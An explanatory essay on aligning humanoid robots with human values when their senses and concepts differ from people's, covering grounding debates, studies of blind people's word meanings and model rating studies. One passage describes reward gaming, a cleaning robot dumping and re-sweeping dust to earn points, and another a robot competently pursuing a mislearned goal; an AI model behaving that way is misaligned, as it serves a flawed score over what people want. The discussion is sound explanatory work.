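# Aligning robots with human values and needs when their experience of the world differs from ours

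## How does a robot's experience differ from ours, and why does that affect values?

Value alignment means making a machine's behaviour serve what people actually value, not a flawed statement of it. Much of the writing on the subject concerns software that answers in text. A robot that works among people poses a further difficulty, because people instruct it in words such as "warm", "careful" and "enough", which they learned through bodies, senses and needs that the robot lacks. Roboticists and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some treat it as an engineering problem that better sensors and better questions can solve. Others hold that a machine that has never been cold cannot share anyone's concern about warmth, however well it uses the word.

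A request for a bath illustrates most of the problem. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine an understaffed public care home in 2036 where humanoid robots do chores. Their essay opens with an instruction to one of these robots: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The robot has to turn "toasty" into a temperature. Suppose its designers gave it a thermometer and a target of 40 °C. The thermometer measures the water, so its reading is the same whoever is about to get in.

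The nerve endings that respond to warmth and cold lie inside the skin, so they respond to the skin's own temperature, and most strongly while it is changing. A resident who has just come in from a winter garden may find water at 40 °C painfully hot on her hands, while a neighbour who has spent the afternoon under a blanket finds it pleasant. After ten minutes in the tub, neither notices much warmth, although the water has hardly cooled. John Locke remarked in the seventeenth century that the same water can feel cold to one hand and warm to the other. Anyone can test this by holding one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then putting both into a lukewarm bowl.

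Diabetes, a stroke or a spinal injury can dull or remove the sense of heat in the feet and legs, and a resident with that kind of damage may sit in scalding water without complaint. A robot that filled the tub and waited for somebody to object would fail the residents whom the water can hurt most. A thermometer is more reliable in these cases. Alan Moritz and F. C. Henriques, who studied burns on pigs and human volunteers in the 1940s, found that the damage depends on both temperature and time. Skin at 44 °C took about six hours to burn, and skin at 60 °C took about five seconds. A robot can track both quantities with a thermometer and a clock. These instruments measure danger well but are a poor guide to comfort, and a resident who asks for a "nice and toasty" bath wants it to be both comfortable and safe.

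### The basic terms

An engineer who wants a machine to pursue a goal usually writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. The machine then looks for behaviour that earns a high total, but the numbers may leave out something people care about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, a review of more than a hundred robotics papers, retell a standard example in which a robot must sweep dust off a floor and is rewarded for the amount it collects. Suppose the rule gives one point per gram. Sweeping up the 100 grams in a room earns 100 points, and the robot can earn 100 more each time it tips the dust out and sweeps it up again. The person wanted a clean house, but the rule has no term for covering every room or for leaving the floor no dirtier than before.

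Embodiment means having a body whose sensors and movements shape what an agent can perceive, do and learn. In this literature, an agent is anything that observes and acts, whether a person or a machine. Two robots with identical software but different bodies learn different things. For example, a wheeled robot never gathers data from climbing stairs.

Grounding is the connection between a word or symbol and the things, experiences or actions it is about. For the resident, "toasty" connects to baths she remembers. A programmer may have connected the word to a temperature in a robot with a thermometer. A language model's training connects it first to other words, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether such connections can amount to meaning.

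An observation is the information an agent's senses provide about the state of the world. A representation is the simplified description that the agent builds from its observations and uses to reason. Both people and machines need this simplification. Bobu and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people attend to what a task requires and often ignore the rest. In their example, a person judging whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape looks at each from several sides and builds a rough three-dimensional model of it. She also sees the objects' colour and the light in the room, but her model need not include them.

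### One state, two observations

Bobu and colleagues express this in mathematical notation. They write *s* for the state of the world, which could in theory describe everything down to the atoms, though no agent has access to it in practice. The human receives an observation *o*<sub>H</sub> and the robot an observation *o*<sub>R</sub> of the same state through different senses. Because those senses may be noisy, each observation follows a probability distribution that depends on the state, P(*o*<sub>H</sub> | *s*) for the human and P(*o*<sub>R</sub> | *s*) for the robot. Each agent then turns its observations into a representation, φ<sub>H</sub>(*o*<sub>H</sub>) for the human and φ<sub>R</sub>(*o*<sub>R</sub>) for the robot. A reward function *r*\* over states represents what the person wants. The person knows this function implicitly, and the robot has to learn it.

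The bath fits this scheme if *s* includes the bather as well as the water. Let *w* be the temperature of the water, *k* the temperature of the bather's skin, and *n* a number between 0 and 1 for how well her nerves work. The thermometer delivers *o*<sub>R</sub> = *w*. As a crude stand-in for what the bather feels on getting in, take *o*<sub>H</sub> = *n*(*w* − *k*), which ignores adaptation, pain and much else. Three residents each get into water at 40 °C:

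| Resident | Water *w* | Skin *k* | Nerves *n* | Robot's observation | Human's observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From under a blanket | 40 °C | 33 °C | 1 | 40 | 7 |
| From a winter garden | 40 °C | 20 °C | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Without sensation in the legs | 40 °C | 33 °C | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The robot observes 40 in every row, so any rule that uses only this observation must give the three baths the same score. If the residents would score them differently, the rule is wrong about at least one bath. More training on thermometer readings or a larger model will not help, because the missing facts are not in the data.

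Other sources of information do help. An infrared camera could estimate the temperature of the skin, a care record could mention the nerve damage, and the robot could ask. Past observations are useful too. In Bobu and colleagues' scheme, the human and the robot both work from a sequence of observations over time, so a robot whose camera recorded the resident coming in from the snow has some evidence about her hands. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot's raw observations can capture everything in the human's representation only if they contain enough information. They add that learning from raw, high-dimensional data takes a very large number of varied examples, which people do not have the time to supply.

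The last row of the table shows a limit of treating humans as the ultimate evaluators of what a robot does, as Bobu and colleagues do. That assumption seems right for most household tasks, but the resident without sensation has an observation of 0 whether the bath is at 40 °C or 60 °C. She does not want a burn, so her reward function over states, *r*\*, ranks the hotter bath far lower, but she cannot tell the two baths apart by touch. A robot that copied her observation perfectly would also miss the difference.

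### What a current robot has to work with

A typical humanoid robot has colour cameras and often a depth camera, which measures the distance to the nearest surface at each point in the image. Force sensors, commonly at the wrists, measure how hard the hands push and pull, and some hands have pressure-sensitive pads on the fingertips. Encoders measure the angle of each joint. An inertial sensor in the trunk measures tilt and acceleration, which the robot needs for balance. Microphones pick up speech.

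Software has already interpreted some of what engineers count as a robot's observations. Bobu and colleagues list joint angles and images that combine colour with depth, but also the positions of objects and "bounding boxes", the rectangles that recognition software draws around each thing it detects, with a label such as "cup". If the software has no label for hearing aids, the part of the system that decides where to set down a tray may never receive information about a hearing aid on the bedside table.

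Two kinds of trained model commonly connect these inputs to behaviour. A vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text, takes a picture of the room and the resident's request and produces a plan in words, such as "go to the bathroom, put in the plug, open the hot tap". A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a short instruction, such as "open the hot tap", into movements of the arm and hand, which it corrects at least several times a second. Some robots use one model for both jobs. Conventional control software usually runs beneath the models to keep the robot upright and limit its force.

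None of the sensors listed above measures water temperature. Unless the designers add a probe, the planner has to rely on indirect signs, such as steam in the image and the position of the tap, and on whatever its training text said about baths. That text is useful because it very likely includes the advice to test the water before anyone gets in, and a VLM may well include that step in its plan. But the robot would be unable to carry it out, because a force sensor can't measure temperature.

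### Three gaps

The differences between a robot and the people around it fall roughly into perceptual, conceptual and motivational ones.

The perceptual gap is a difference in senses, which biologists described long before roboticists did. Jakob von Uexküll, a Baltic German biologist, used the word *Umwelt*, German for "surroundings", to mean the world as it exists for a particular animal, made up of what it can sense and do. His best-known example, from a 1934 book, is the tick, whose Umwelt contains very little of what exists for a deer in the same wood. The tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a substance given off by the skin of mammals, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it crawls through the hair to a bare patch and bites. The mammal's colour and the noise it makes play no part. Uexküll reported that a tick will suck up any liquid of the right temperature,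 even if it isn't blood.

A robot has an Umwelt only by analogy, since nobody has shown that the world appears to a robot at all. The analogy is still useful in practice because a robot can fail to detect things that a person sees easily. Many depth cameras send out infrared light and measure what comes back, but clear glass lets much of that light through. A tumbler on a bedside table can therefore leave a hole in the depth image, or appear to be as far away as the wall behind it. A resident sees the tumbler at once by its rim and highlights. Robots sense some other things better than people do. For example, an encoder measures the angle of a joint far more exactly than anybody can feel the angle of their own elbow.

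A robot and a person who sense the same things can still have a conceptual gap, meaning that they sort what they observe into different categories. Bobu and colleagues use the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee, where the relevant aspects may include the efficiency of the movement, the angle of the mug and its distance from the user's possessions. A robot that represents only efficiency and angle will hold the mug level and take the shortest route, even if that route passes over an open photograph album. Its camera records the album, but the robot has no category for things that coffee would ruin or for things that belong to somebody. Such categories are hard to infer from an image. For example, one of two identical cups on a shelf may have belonged to the resident's late husband. The label "cup" is correct for both but gives the robot no reason to keep his out of the dishwasher,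 as she would want.

The motivational gap concerns what an agent needs and what can go badly for it. Hunger, tiredness and pain give a person information about the body, but they also feel urgent, interrupt other plans and get worse if ignored. The closest thing in a robot is the battery level. When the charge falls below a threshold, say 15 per cent, the software sends the robot to its charger. The battery level influences behaviour, as hunger does, but a designer chose the threshold and could change it. A robot that runs out of charge has usually suffered no damage and will work as before once somebody recharges it, whereas a person who goes without food for long enough suffers lasting harm.

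This difference affects values because people use their own needs as evidence about other people's. A carer who has been thirsty does not need a rule to see that a resident with pills in her hand and an empty glass should not have to wait an hour for water. A robot has to learn this from instructions, text or examples. It may well succeed, since no carer has lived through everything that residents live through, and young nurses look after people with arthritis competently. Some researchers propose building machines with artificial needs of their own, but it is disputed whether that would bring a robot closer to human values or give it interests that compete with them.

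The gaps do not always occur together. A person steering a robot remotely through its cameras shares the resident's categories and knows what a burn is like, but cannot feel the water. An engineer could cover a robot's hand with excellent artificial skin without giving it a category for keepsakes. Milder versions of all three gaps exist between people. For example, a carer with warm hands can misjudge a bath for a resident with cold feet, which is one reason to use a thermometer. Still, two people have the same general kind of body, so each can make a fair first guess about the other, whereas a person and a robot cannot count on such guesses.

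### How a different observation becomes a wrong value

A robot that observes the world differently from people may have the right goal but too little information to reach it. If it learns its goal from people, this difference can also cause it to learn the wrong goal.

The resident in the earlier example comes in from the winter garden, and the robot fills the tub to 40 °C. She puts a hand in, says the water is far too hot, and has the robot add cold water until the thermometer reads 36 °C. The robot's software stores the correction as a preference for baths at 36 °C. The next evening she comes from a heated sitting room, and a bath at 36 °C feels tepid to her. Her preference has not changed, since on both evenings she wanted water that felt warm and did not hurt. The robot correctly recorded the temperature she chose, but it mistakenly treated her judgement about a feeling as a judgement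 about a thermometer reading.

According to Bobu and colleagues, the general problem is that a person's demonstrations and corrections depend on the person's representation, φ<sub>H</sub>(*o*<sub>H</sub>), while the robot's learning method interprets them as if they depended on the robot's own, φ<sub>R</sub>(*o*<sub>R</sub>). If the two differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward function and then pursue it competently. Imitation can fail in the same way. A robot that copies how a carer turns a tap, but cannot sense the warmth on her wrist that made her stop, learns how far she turned it that day but not how warm the water should be.

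The paper concludes that it is unreasonable to assume robot and human representations will match by themselves, and it defines the degree of match mathematically so that engineers can improve it. It accepts that a robot and a person can never perceive the world in the same way, and sets the more modest aim that both should make sense of their observations similarly. In the bath example, the robot would never feel warmth, but its description of the situation would include the bather's skin and nerves, because her comfort and safety depend on them. It is harder to say whether such a description is enough for every human value, because dignity and loneliness lack the well-understood physical cause that warmth has, and no engineer knows which sensor to add for them.

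### Why a body raises the stakes

When a text assistant only answers questions, a person decides whether to act on the answer. Someone told that a bath should be 60 °C can doubt the figure, look it up or feel the water first. A robot that fills the tub removes some of those checks. If it also lifts the resident into the water, it removes the last of them, leaving only seconds to notice the error before the water burns. Unlike a wrong answer, a burn or a broken hip can't be fixed with a correction. The difference is smaller for software that acts by itself, for instance by sending payments, though any physical harm it causes is usually less direct.

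Repetition makes this worse. Rachman and colleagues consider a machine that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it would make 100 mistakes, and it would need to be 99.99 per cent reliable to make only one. Errors also accumulate within a task. If running a bath takes fifty movements and the errors are independent, the chance of making none is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 per cent, so roughly four baths in ten would include a slip. Most slips would be trivial, such as a fumbled plug.

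Reliability in this sense is different from value alignment, and a high score on one can hide a failure on the other. A robot that fills the tub with water at exactly 40 °C every evening, as its designers intended, is perfectly reliable, even though 40 °C is sometimes wrong for the person getting in.

### How near this is

Most robots in use are very different from the machine in the care home. Rachman and colleagues report around 5 million industrial robots, nearly all of which repeat a single job, such as painting cars. Humanoids are few, but their number is growing fast. They report about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, linking to a press release by Yano Research, a Japanese market research firm.

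Other counts support Yano's starting point better than its projection of 82,000 for 2026. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that manufacturers produced fewer than 2,000 humanoids in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that Counterpoint counted at least another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total above 38,000. To reach 82,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 44,000 in the last three months, more than in the previous nine. The projection therefore looks too high, unless Yano counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out.

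Some forecasts have also been too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast that annual shipments would reach 38,000 only in 2030. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers passed that number by the end of September 2026.

Shipment figures are a poor guide to how many of these machines work beside people who depend on them. IDC (2026), another market research firm, counts more than 18,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 and says over 85 per cent of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, excludes consumer and military machines and counts about 7,000 sold in 2025. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of those were not doing productive work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment,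 but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Research institutions bought some of these robots, and companies bought others to generate training data.

Homes are a small part of this so far, but household robots are already on sale. *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* (Live Science, August 2026) lists 1X's Neo Gamma, which folds shirts and answers the door, at around $20,000. It also lists Panther, a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese firm UniX AI that makes beds, cleans toilets and fries eggs. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics hires out robots for $30 an hour to vacuum and wipe counters, in a pilot open to 1,000 homes. Live Science cautions that not all humanoids are as independent as they look. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. He said that three years earlier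 he would have predicted that he would probably not live to see it.

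## Does understanding a word require having lived what it describes?

People talk sensibly about many things that have never happened to them. A midwife who has never given birth can explain labour to a frightened patient, and a historian can explain the plague. Both can draw on similar experiences, since the midwife has been in pain and the historian has been ill. A robot has never been in pain or ill, and several well-known arguments conclude that its words would therefore be empty, or at least mean something different from ours.

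"Understanding" a word covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. A nurse knows what "scald" refers to if she can recognise scalds and tell them from rashes. She knows what follows from a scald if she can work out that the skin may blister and that a toddler is in more danger than an adult. She knows what a scald is like if she has had one or can imagine it from other burns. A student may have memorised the consequences of scalds without being able to recognise one, while a toddler who has just been scalded knows what it is like but little else about it.

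### A dictionary with no way out

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which discusses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches one they understand. Harnad calls this difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone learning a first language, and a purely symbolic program is in the same position.

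A dictionary of five words is enough to show the structure:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| hot | not cold |
| cold | not hot |
| pleasant | not nasty |
| nasty | not pleasant |
| toasty | hot and pleasant |

*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) treats words like "not" and "and" as having rules of use but not referring to anything in the world. Suppose a learner can already use these words and has a dictionary. The dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold" and "cold" as "not hot", and it defines "pleasant" and "nasty" in the same way. It defines "toasty" as "hot and pleasant". If the learner finds out what "hot" refers to by touching things, it can work out "cold" from the definition. To understand "toasty", it must also learn "pleasant" or "nasty" by some means other than a definition. A robot with a temperature probe can learn what "hot" and "cold" refer to, but the probe doesn't help it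 learn "pleasant" or "nasty".

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats real dictionaries in the same way, as networks of words that define one another, and examines how many words a learner would have to ground directly. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues estimated that about 1 per cent of a dictionary's words, suitably chosen, can define all the rest. They also found that each dictionary has a huge number of such sets. So if Harnad is right, a learner needs direct experience for surprisingly few words, and no particular word has to be among them.

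### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar argument to language models. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent. They argue that a system that learns only from text has no way to work out which intents go with which expressions, because text contains only form.

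Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. It handles small talk well. Then the castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult, or how to use some sticks to fend off an attacking bear. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks or bears are.

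That prediction has not held up well for language models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that models often give plausible replies to questions of this kind. In their version, the castaways may never notice the switch, and the question becomes whether the octopus's signals are about coconuts or only look that way to a human reader. I don't think a behavioural test can settle that question, since the revised story stipulates perfect behaviour.

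Bender and Koller aim their argument at systems that learn from form alone, and they allow that pairing text with other data could change their conclusion. Vision-language models learn from text paired with images, so Bender and Koller's octopus is a poor comparison for a robot that has to find a cup. The comparison fits better when a resident says "toasty" and the robot has no temperature probe. Some of a robot's words can be grounded through its sensors and others only through text.

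### The bat and the lion

In Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats navigate by echoes, and humans have no sense that works quite like this. Someone can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but she learns only what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does. Nagel's premises are that facts about experience are accessible only from a particular point of view, and that a creature can take up another's point of view only if the two are enough alike. Conversely, he says, a Martian scientist without sight could understand lightning and rainbows as physical events but would never grasp the human concepts of them.

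If Nagel is right, a robot with a thermometer, like the Martian, could know everything physical about a warm bath and still miss what the resident enjoys in it. But his argument does not rule out referring to an experience, or reasoning about it, without having had it. A zoologist who has no idea what echolocation is like can keep a colony of bats healthy for years. Nagel himself thinks people can tell that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, which people recognise because they feel their own versions.

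In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein writes, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He offers little argument for this there, so readers have to find its premises in the rest of the book. Just before the remark, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still cannot understand its people. On the usual reading, words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, and a lion's activities are too unlike ours for its words to connect with anything we do.

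The bat and the lion support different conclusions, though people often cite them together. Wittgenstein denied that a word such as "pain" gets its meaning by naming a private feeling. He compares the feeling to a beetle in a box that only its owner can look into. People could go on using the word "beetle" in the same way even if their boxes held different things, or nothing. On this view, a robot's inability to feel warmth would not by itself stop it from using "warm" as people do. A greater obstacle would be that it never bathes, dresses for the weather or complains of a draught. Yet a robot that runs baths every evening takes part in bathing, though only as a carer, and Wittgenstein does not say how much participation is enough.

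Liu (2023), in *Grounding for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people could not understand each other at all without shared sensorimotor experiences and feelings, because speakers describe only a tiny part of any situation and leave the listener to fill in the rest from similar experience. For example, a resident who asks for a bath does not mention that the water should stay in the tub. But Liu also counts being told about something as indirect experience, as when a person who has never seen a wolf hears that wolves look like dogs and hunt. This leaves open how much a listener can understand from being told.

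### Grounding at second hand

Harnad thinks a small set of words grounded in the senses can ground many others. In his 1990 paper, a learner first learns to recognise horses and stripes by sight, then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The learner has never seen a zebra but could identify one at first sight, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad now calls grounding through the senses direct grounding, and grounding through descriptions indirect or verbal grounding. He thinks ChatGPT lacks direct grounding and depends on that of the people who wrote its training text.

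Harnad also holds that a robot would be in a different position from a chatbot. John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could follow a conversational program's rules by hand and produce perfect Chinese replies without understanding any of them. Harnad accepts this argument for a program that only exchanges text. He rejects it for a robot whose talk fits what it can recognise and do, because a person following rules on paper would not be seeing or touching anything by doing so. His test for such a robot is whether it can match people at discriminating, identifying and describing what its words refer to. He concedes that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning, but considers it the closest anyone can hope to get.

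Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the idea that every meaning needs an anchor of this kind. They defend a conceptual-role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. The theory suits a word like "rent". Understanding it means knowing how it connects with owing, owning, months and eviction, and looking at a flat does little to help. The theory fits knowledge of what a word implies, and text contains plenty of that knowledge.

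Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something outside the network has to explain why a given one fits our world. The five-word dictionary has this problem. If we swap "hot" with "cold" and "pleasant" with "nasty", the first four definitions remain true, but "toasty" comes to mean cold and nasty. A larger network allows fewer such swaps, because "hot" also connects to fire, summer and sweat. Whether any network made only of words could rule out every swap is disputed.

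In a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think a language model can meet both. People familiar with hot baths wrote its training text, so the text carries information about hot baths. When developers then fine-tune the model to answer accurately, training selects the internal states that help it get the facts right. This also at least partly answers Bender and Koller's claim about pairs, because the *i*'s helped to cause the *e*'s even though they are absent from the text.

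On this account, a body does not automatically give a model any new ability to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the recordings. The model would link every word to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still have learned only from records, not from contact with the world. They also say that a language model attached to a robot gains no new ability to refer just because another component moves the arms. They take vision-language-action models more seriously, because training shapes at least some of those models' internal states according to whether an action succeeds.

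Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the post, asked how this differs from a simple feedback controller, whose settings an engineer also selects because they guide successful behaviour. The comparison is a good one. If the two conditions are enough, the electronics that hold a boiler at 40 °C may well represent temperature, and reference is a modest achievement. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related doubt about what reference is worth if it is no evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that grounded states are probably not sufficient for understanding, and claim only to have shown how such states are possible.

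Others deny even that. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that the problem is still unsolved. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the problem by using content that people have already grounded. In their diagram, a person can reach the world through texts and through experience, while a language model has only texts. This fairly describes a chatbot, but a robot that measures the bath has some access of its own.

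Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) considers how a listener could interpret a stranger's language from scratch. Suppose a woman says the same unfamiliar word each time she pulls her hand out of a steaming tub. The listener will guess that it means "hot", but only by assuming that she believes the water is hot. Without some assumption about her beliefs, the listener couldn't narrow down what the word means. Interpreters therefore have to assume that a speaker is mostly right about the world, and they can make sense of particular disagreements only against a background of agreement. If nobody could find such agreement with the lion, Davidson would say there was no reason to think it was talking.

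Davidson's argument requires shared beliefs about shared objects, but does not obviously require shared sensations. A robot's words could therefore have meaning, since people can watch what it does with the taps while it talks about them. But Davidson also thought meaning required the right causal history, so a humanlike body would not be enough either. In a later paper, he imagined lightning creating an exact physical copy of him in a swamp, and held that the copy's words would mean nothing at first because it had never learned them from anything.

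### What people born blind know about seeing

Psychologists' tests mostly suggest that people born blind can understand facts about colour, rather than only learn them by rote as Locke and other empiricists supposed.

Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar in meaning pairs of verbs were. The 2,041 pairs included verbs of seeing, touching, moving, and giving off light or sound. For the visual verbs, the two groups' judgements were indistinguishable. Blind participants told a long, intense look ("stare") apart from a brief one ("peek"), and a steady light from a flash. The groups did differ on verbs of touch and sound, where blind participants agreed with one another more than sighted participants did.

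In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) compared how about twenty blind and twenty sighted adults reasoned about colour. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour, and thought two cars less likely to match. They gave similar reasons, saying that an animal's or plant's colour depends on its kind, that a sign's colour serves a purpose, and that a car's colour does not. They reasoned in the same way about invented objects, for which nobody could have memorised the answer. The groups differed in their knowledge of particular facts, such as the colour of stop signs, which a sighted person who had never seen one would also lack.

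An earlier study by Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) suggests how such knowledge arises. Twenty blind participants and two sighted groups sorted and ranked animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Their errors indicated that they worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

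People with red-green colour blindness show the same division within one person. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper (1992) asked them to judge how similar colours were, sometimes from patches and sometimes from names alone. They judged reds and greens to be similar when they saw the patches, but when they had only the names, they drew on what they had learned from others and arranged the colours much as people with normal vision do.

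A child's apparent mistakes can show what she means by a word. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985) describes a blind girl named Kelli. When she was told to "look up" at about three years old, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces upwards. When an adult told her she could touch a thing but not look at it, she tapped it, and when she was allowed to look, she explored it all over with her hands. For Kelli, "look" meant exploring with her hands. Her meaning was close enough to the sighted one for conversation, so an observer had to watch her hands to notice the difference. A robot's meaning of "gentle" might also differ from a resident's without anyone noticing.

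### How far the comparison carries

These studies are strong evidence against the claim that understanding a word requires the matching sensation, but they do not show that a machine could understand words without any sensation. Bedny's participants could not see, but they had heard, touched, moved, gone hungry and wanted things all their lives. "Peek" and "stare" differ in duration and intensity, which a person can learn about through sound and touch. Anyone who has searched a drawer by hand knows what it is to look for something. The dictionary research suggests why lacking one sense does so little damage. If many different sets of words can support the rest, a person who cannot ground one set can use another. Harnad holds that some set must still be grounded.

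A robot also lacks different experiences than blind or colour-blind people do. With good cameras, it can tell red from green better than Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants could, but it lacks a body that can be comfortable or in pain, which every blind participant had. The evidence from blindness concerns words like "red" and "sparkle", and we can learn little from it about "cosy", "sore" or "enough".

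People who have never felt pain come closer to the robot's case. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested twelve patients with a rare inborn insensitivity to pain. The patients rated the pain in written or spoken descriptions of injuries much as other people did, and were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But their ratings were lower and varied more for video clips of painful accidents in which the victim's reaction could not be seen or heard. The sample is small, and a robot might do worse than these patients, who knew fear, illness and grief, or better, because it has read more. Still, the results are a warning for the care home, because the patients' knowledge of pain, gained through words, failed them more often when they had to notice for themselves that something must hurt than when somebody described the pain or showed it.

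## How closely do current models' concepts match people's?

Psychologists have long used questionnaires to study what words mean to people. Researchers can give the same questionnaires to language models and measure how closely their answers match people's. The match depends heavily on the kind of question. Models that do well at rating words on a named scale do badly at listing whatever a word brings to mind.

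### How researchers measure the match

In a rating study, volunteers score words on a scale and researchers average the scores. The Lancaster Norms contain ratings of how strongly people experience each of about 40,000 English words through six senses and through actions of five body parts. One of the senses is interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, such as hunger. The Glasgow Norms cover about 5,500 words on scales not tied to a particular sense, such as how exciting or how good or bad a word is.

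To test a model, researchers collect its ratings of the same words and compute a correlation. This is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In the following invented example, people and a model score four words from 0 to 5 for how much people experience them by touch:

| Word | People's score | Model's score | People's rank | Model's rank |
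|---|---|---|---|---|
| blanket | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| knife | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| song | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| rent | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. They differ by 1 for "blanket" and "knife" and by 0 for the other words, so the squared differences add up to 2. The formula for *n* words is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves. For each word, it multiplies the distance from the people's average (2.5) by the distance from the model's average (3). These products add up to 12, and dividing by the overall spread, √(17 × 10), gives about 0.92. Neither correlation would change if the model gave every word an extra point, so a high correlation does not mean that the scores themselves are right.

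Comparing ratings one scale at a time can also miss differences in how the scales combine. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pasta, which may smell as strongly as roses but is more like noodles. Suppose people rate pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 5 and 0. If we plot these ratings as points, pasta is 1 unit from noodles and more than 5 from roses. A model that rates their smell 4, 1 and 5 ranks the three words in the same order as people do. But if it rates all three 2 for taste, its point for pasta is closer to roses than to noodles, and the rank correlation between its distances and people's is only 0.5.

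This comparison of distances is called representational similarity analysis. It works even when two systems share no internal details. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on brains as well as neural networks.

Researchers who collect ratings tell participants which quality to think about. In free listing, participants see a word and write down what comes to mind, and coders sort the answers afterwards. Given "sympathy", someone might write "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A coder would class "hug" as something the senses can pick up, "friends" as a social situation, "joy" as an inner state and "sun" as a loose association, so each category would get a quarter of the answers. For each category, researchers then correlate its share of people's answers with its share of models' answers across hundreds of words.

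### Good on feelings, poor on movement

For their preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words in early summer 2023. GPT-4's median correlation with human ratings was 0.57 on the sensory and motor scales and 0.77 on the other scales. GPT-3.5's median correlations were 0.35 and 0.64.

The models at first replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience a word instead of how much "you" do. The results measure how well a model predicts what people report, which a robot in a care home would also need to know.

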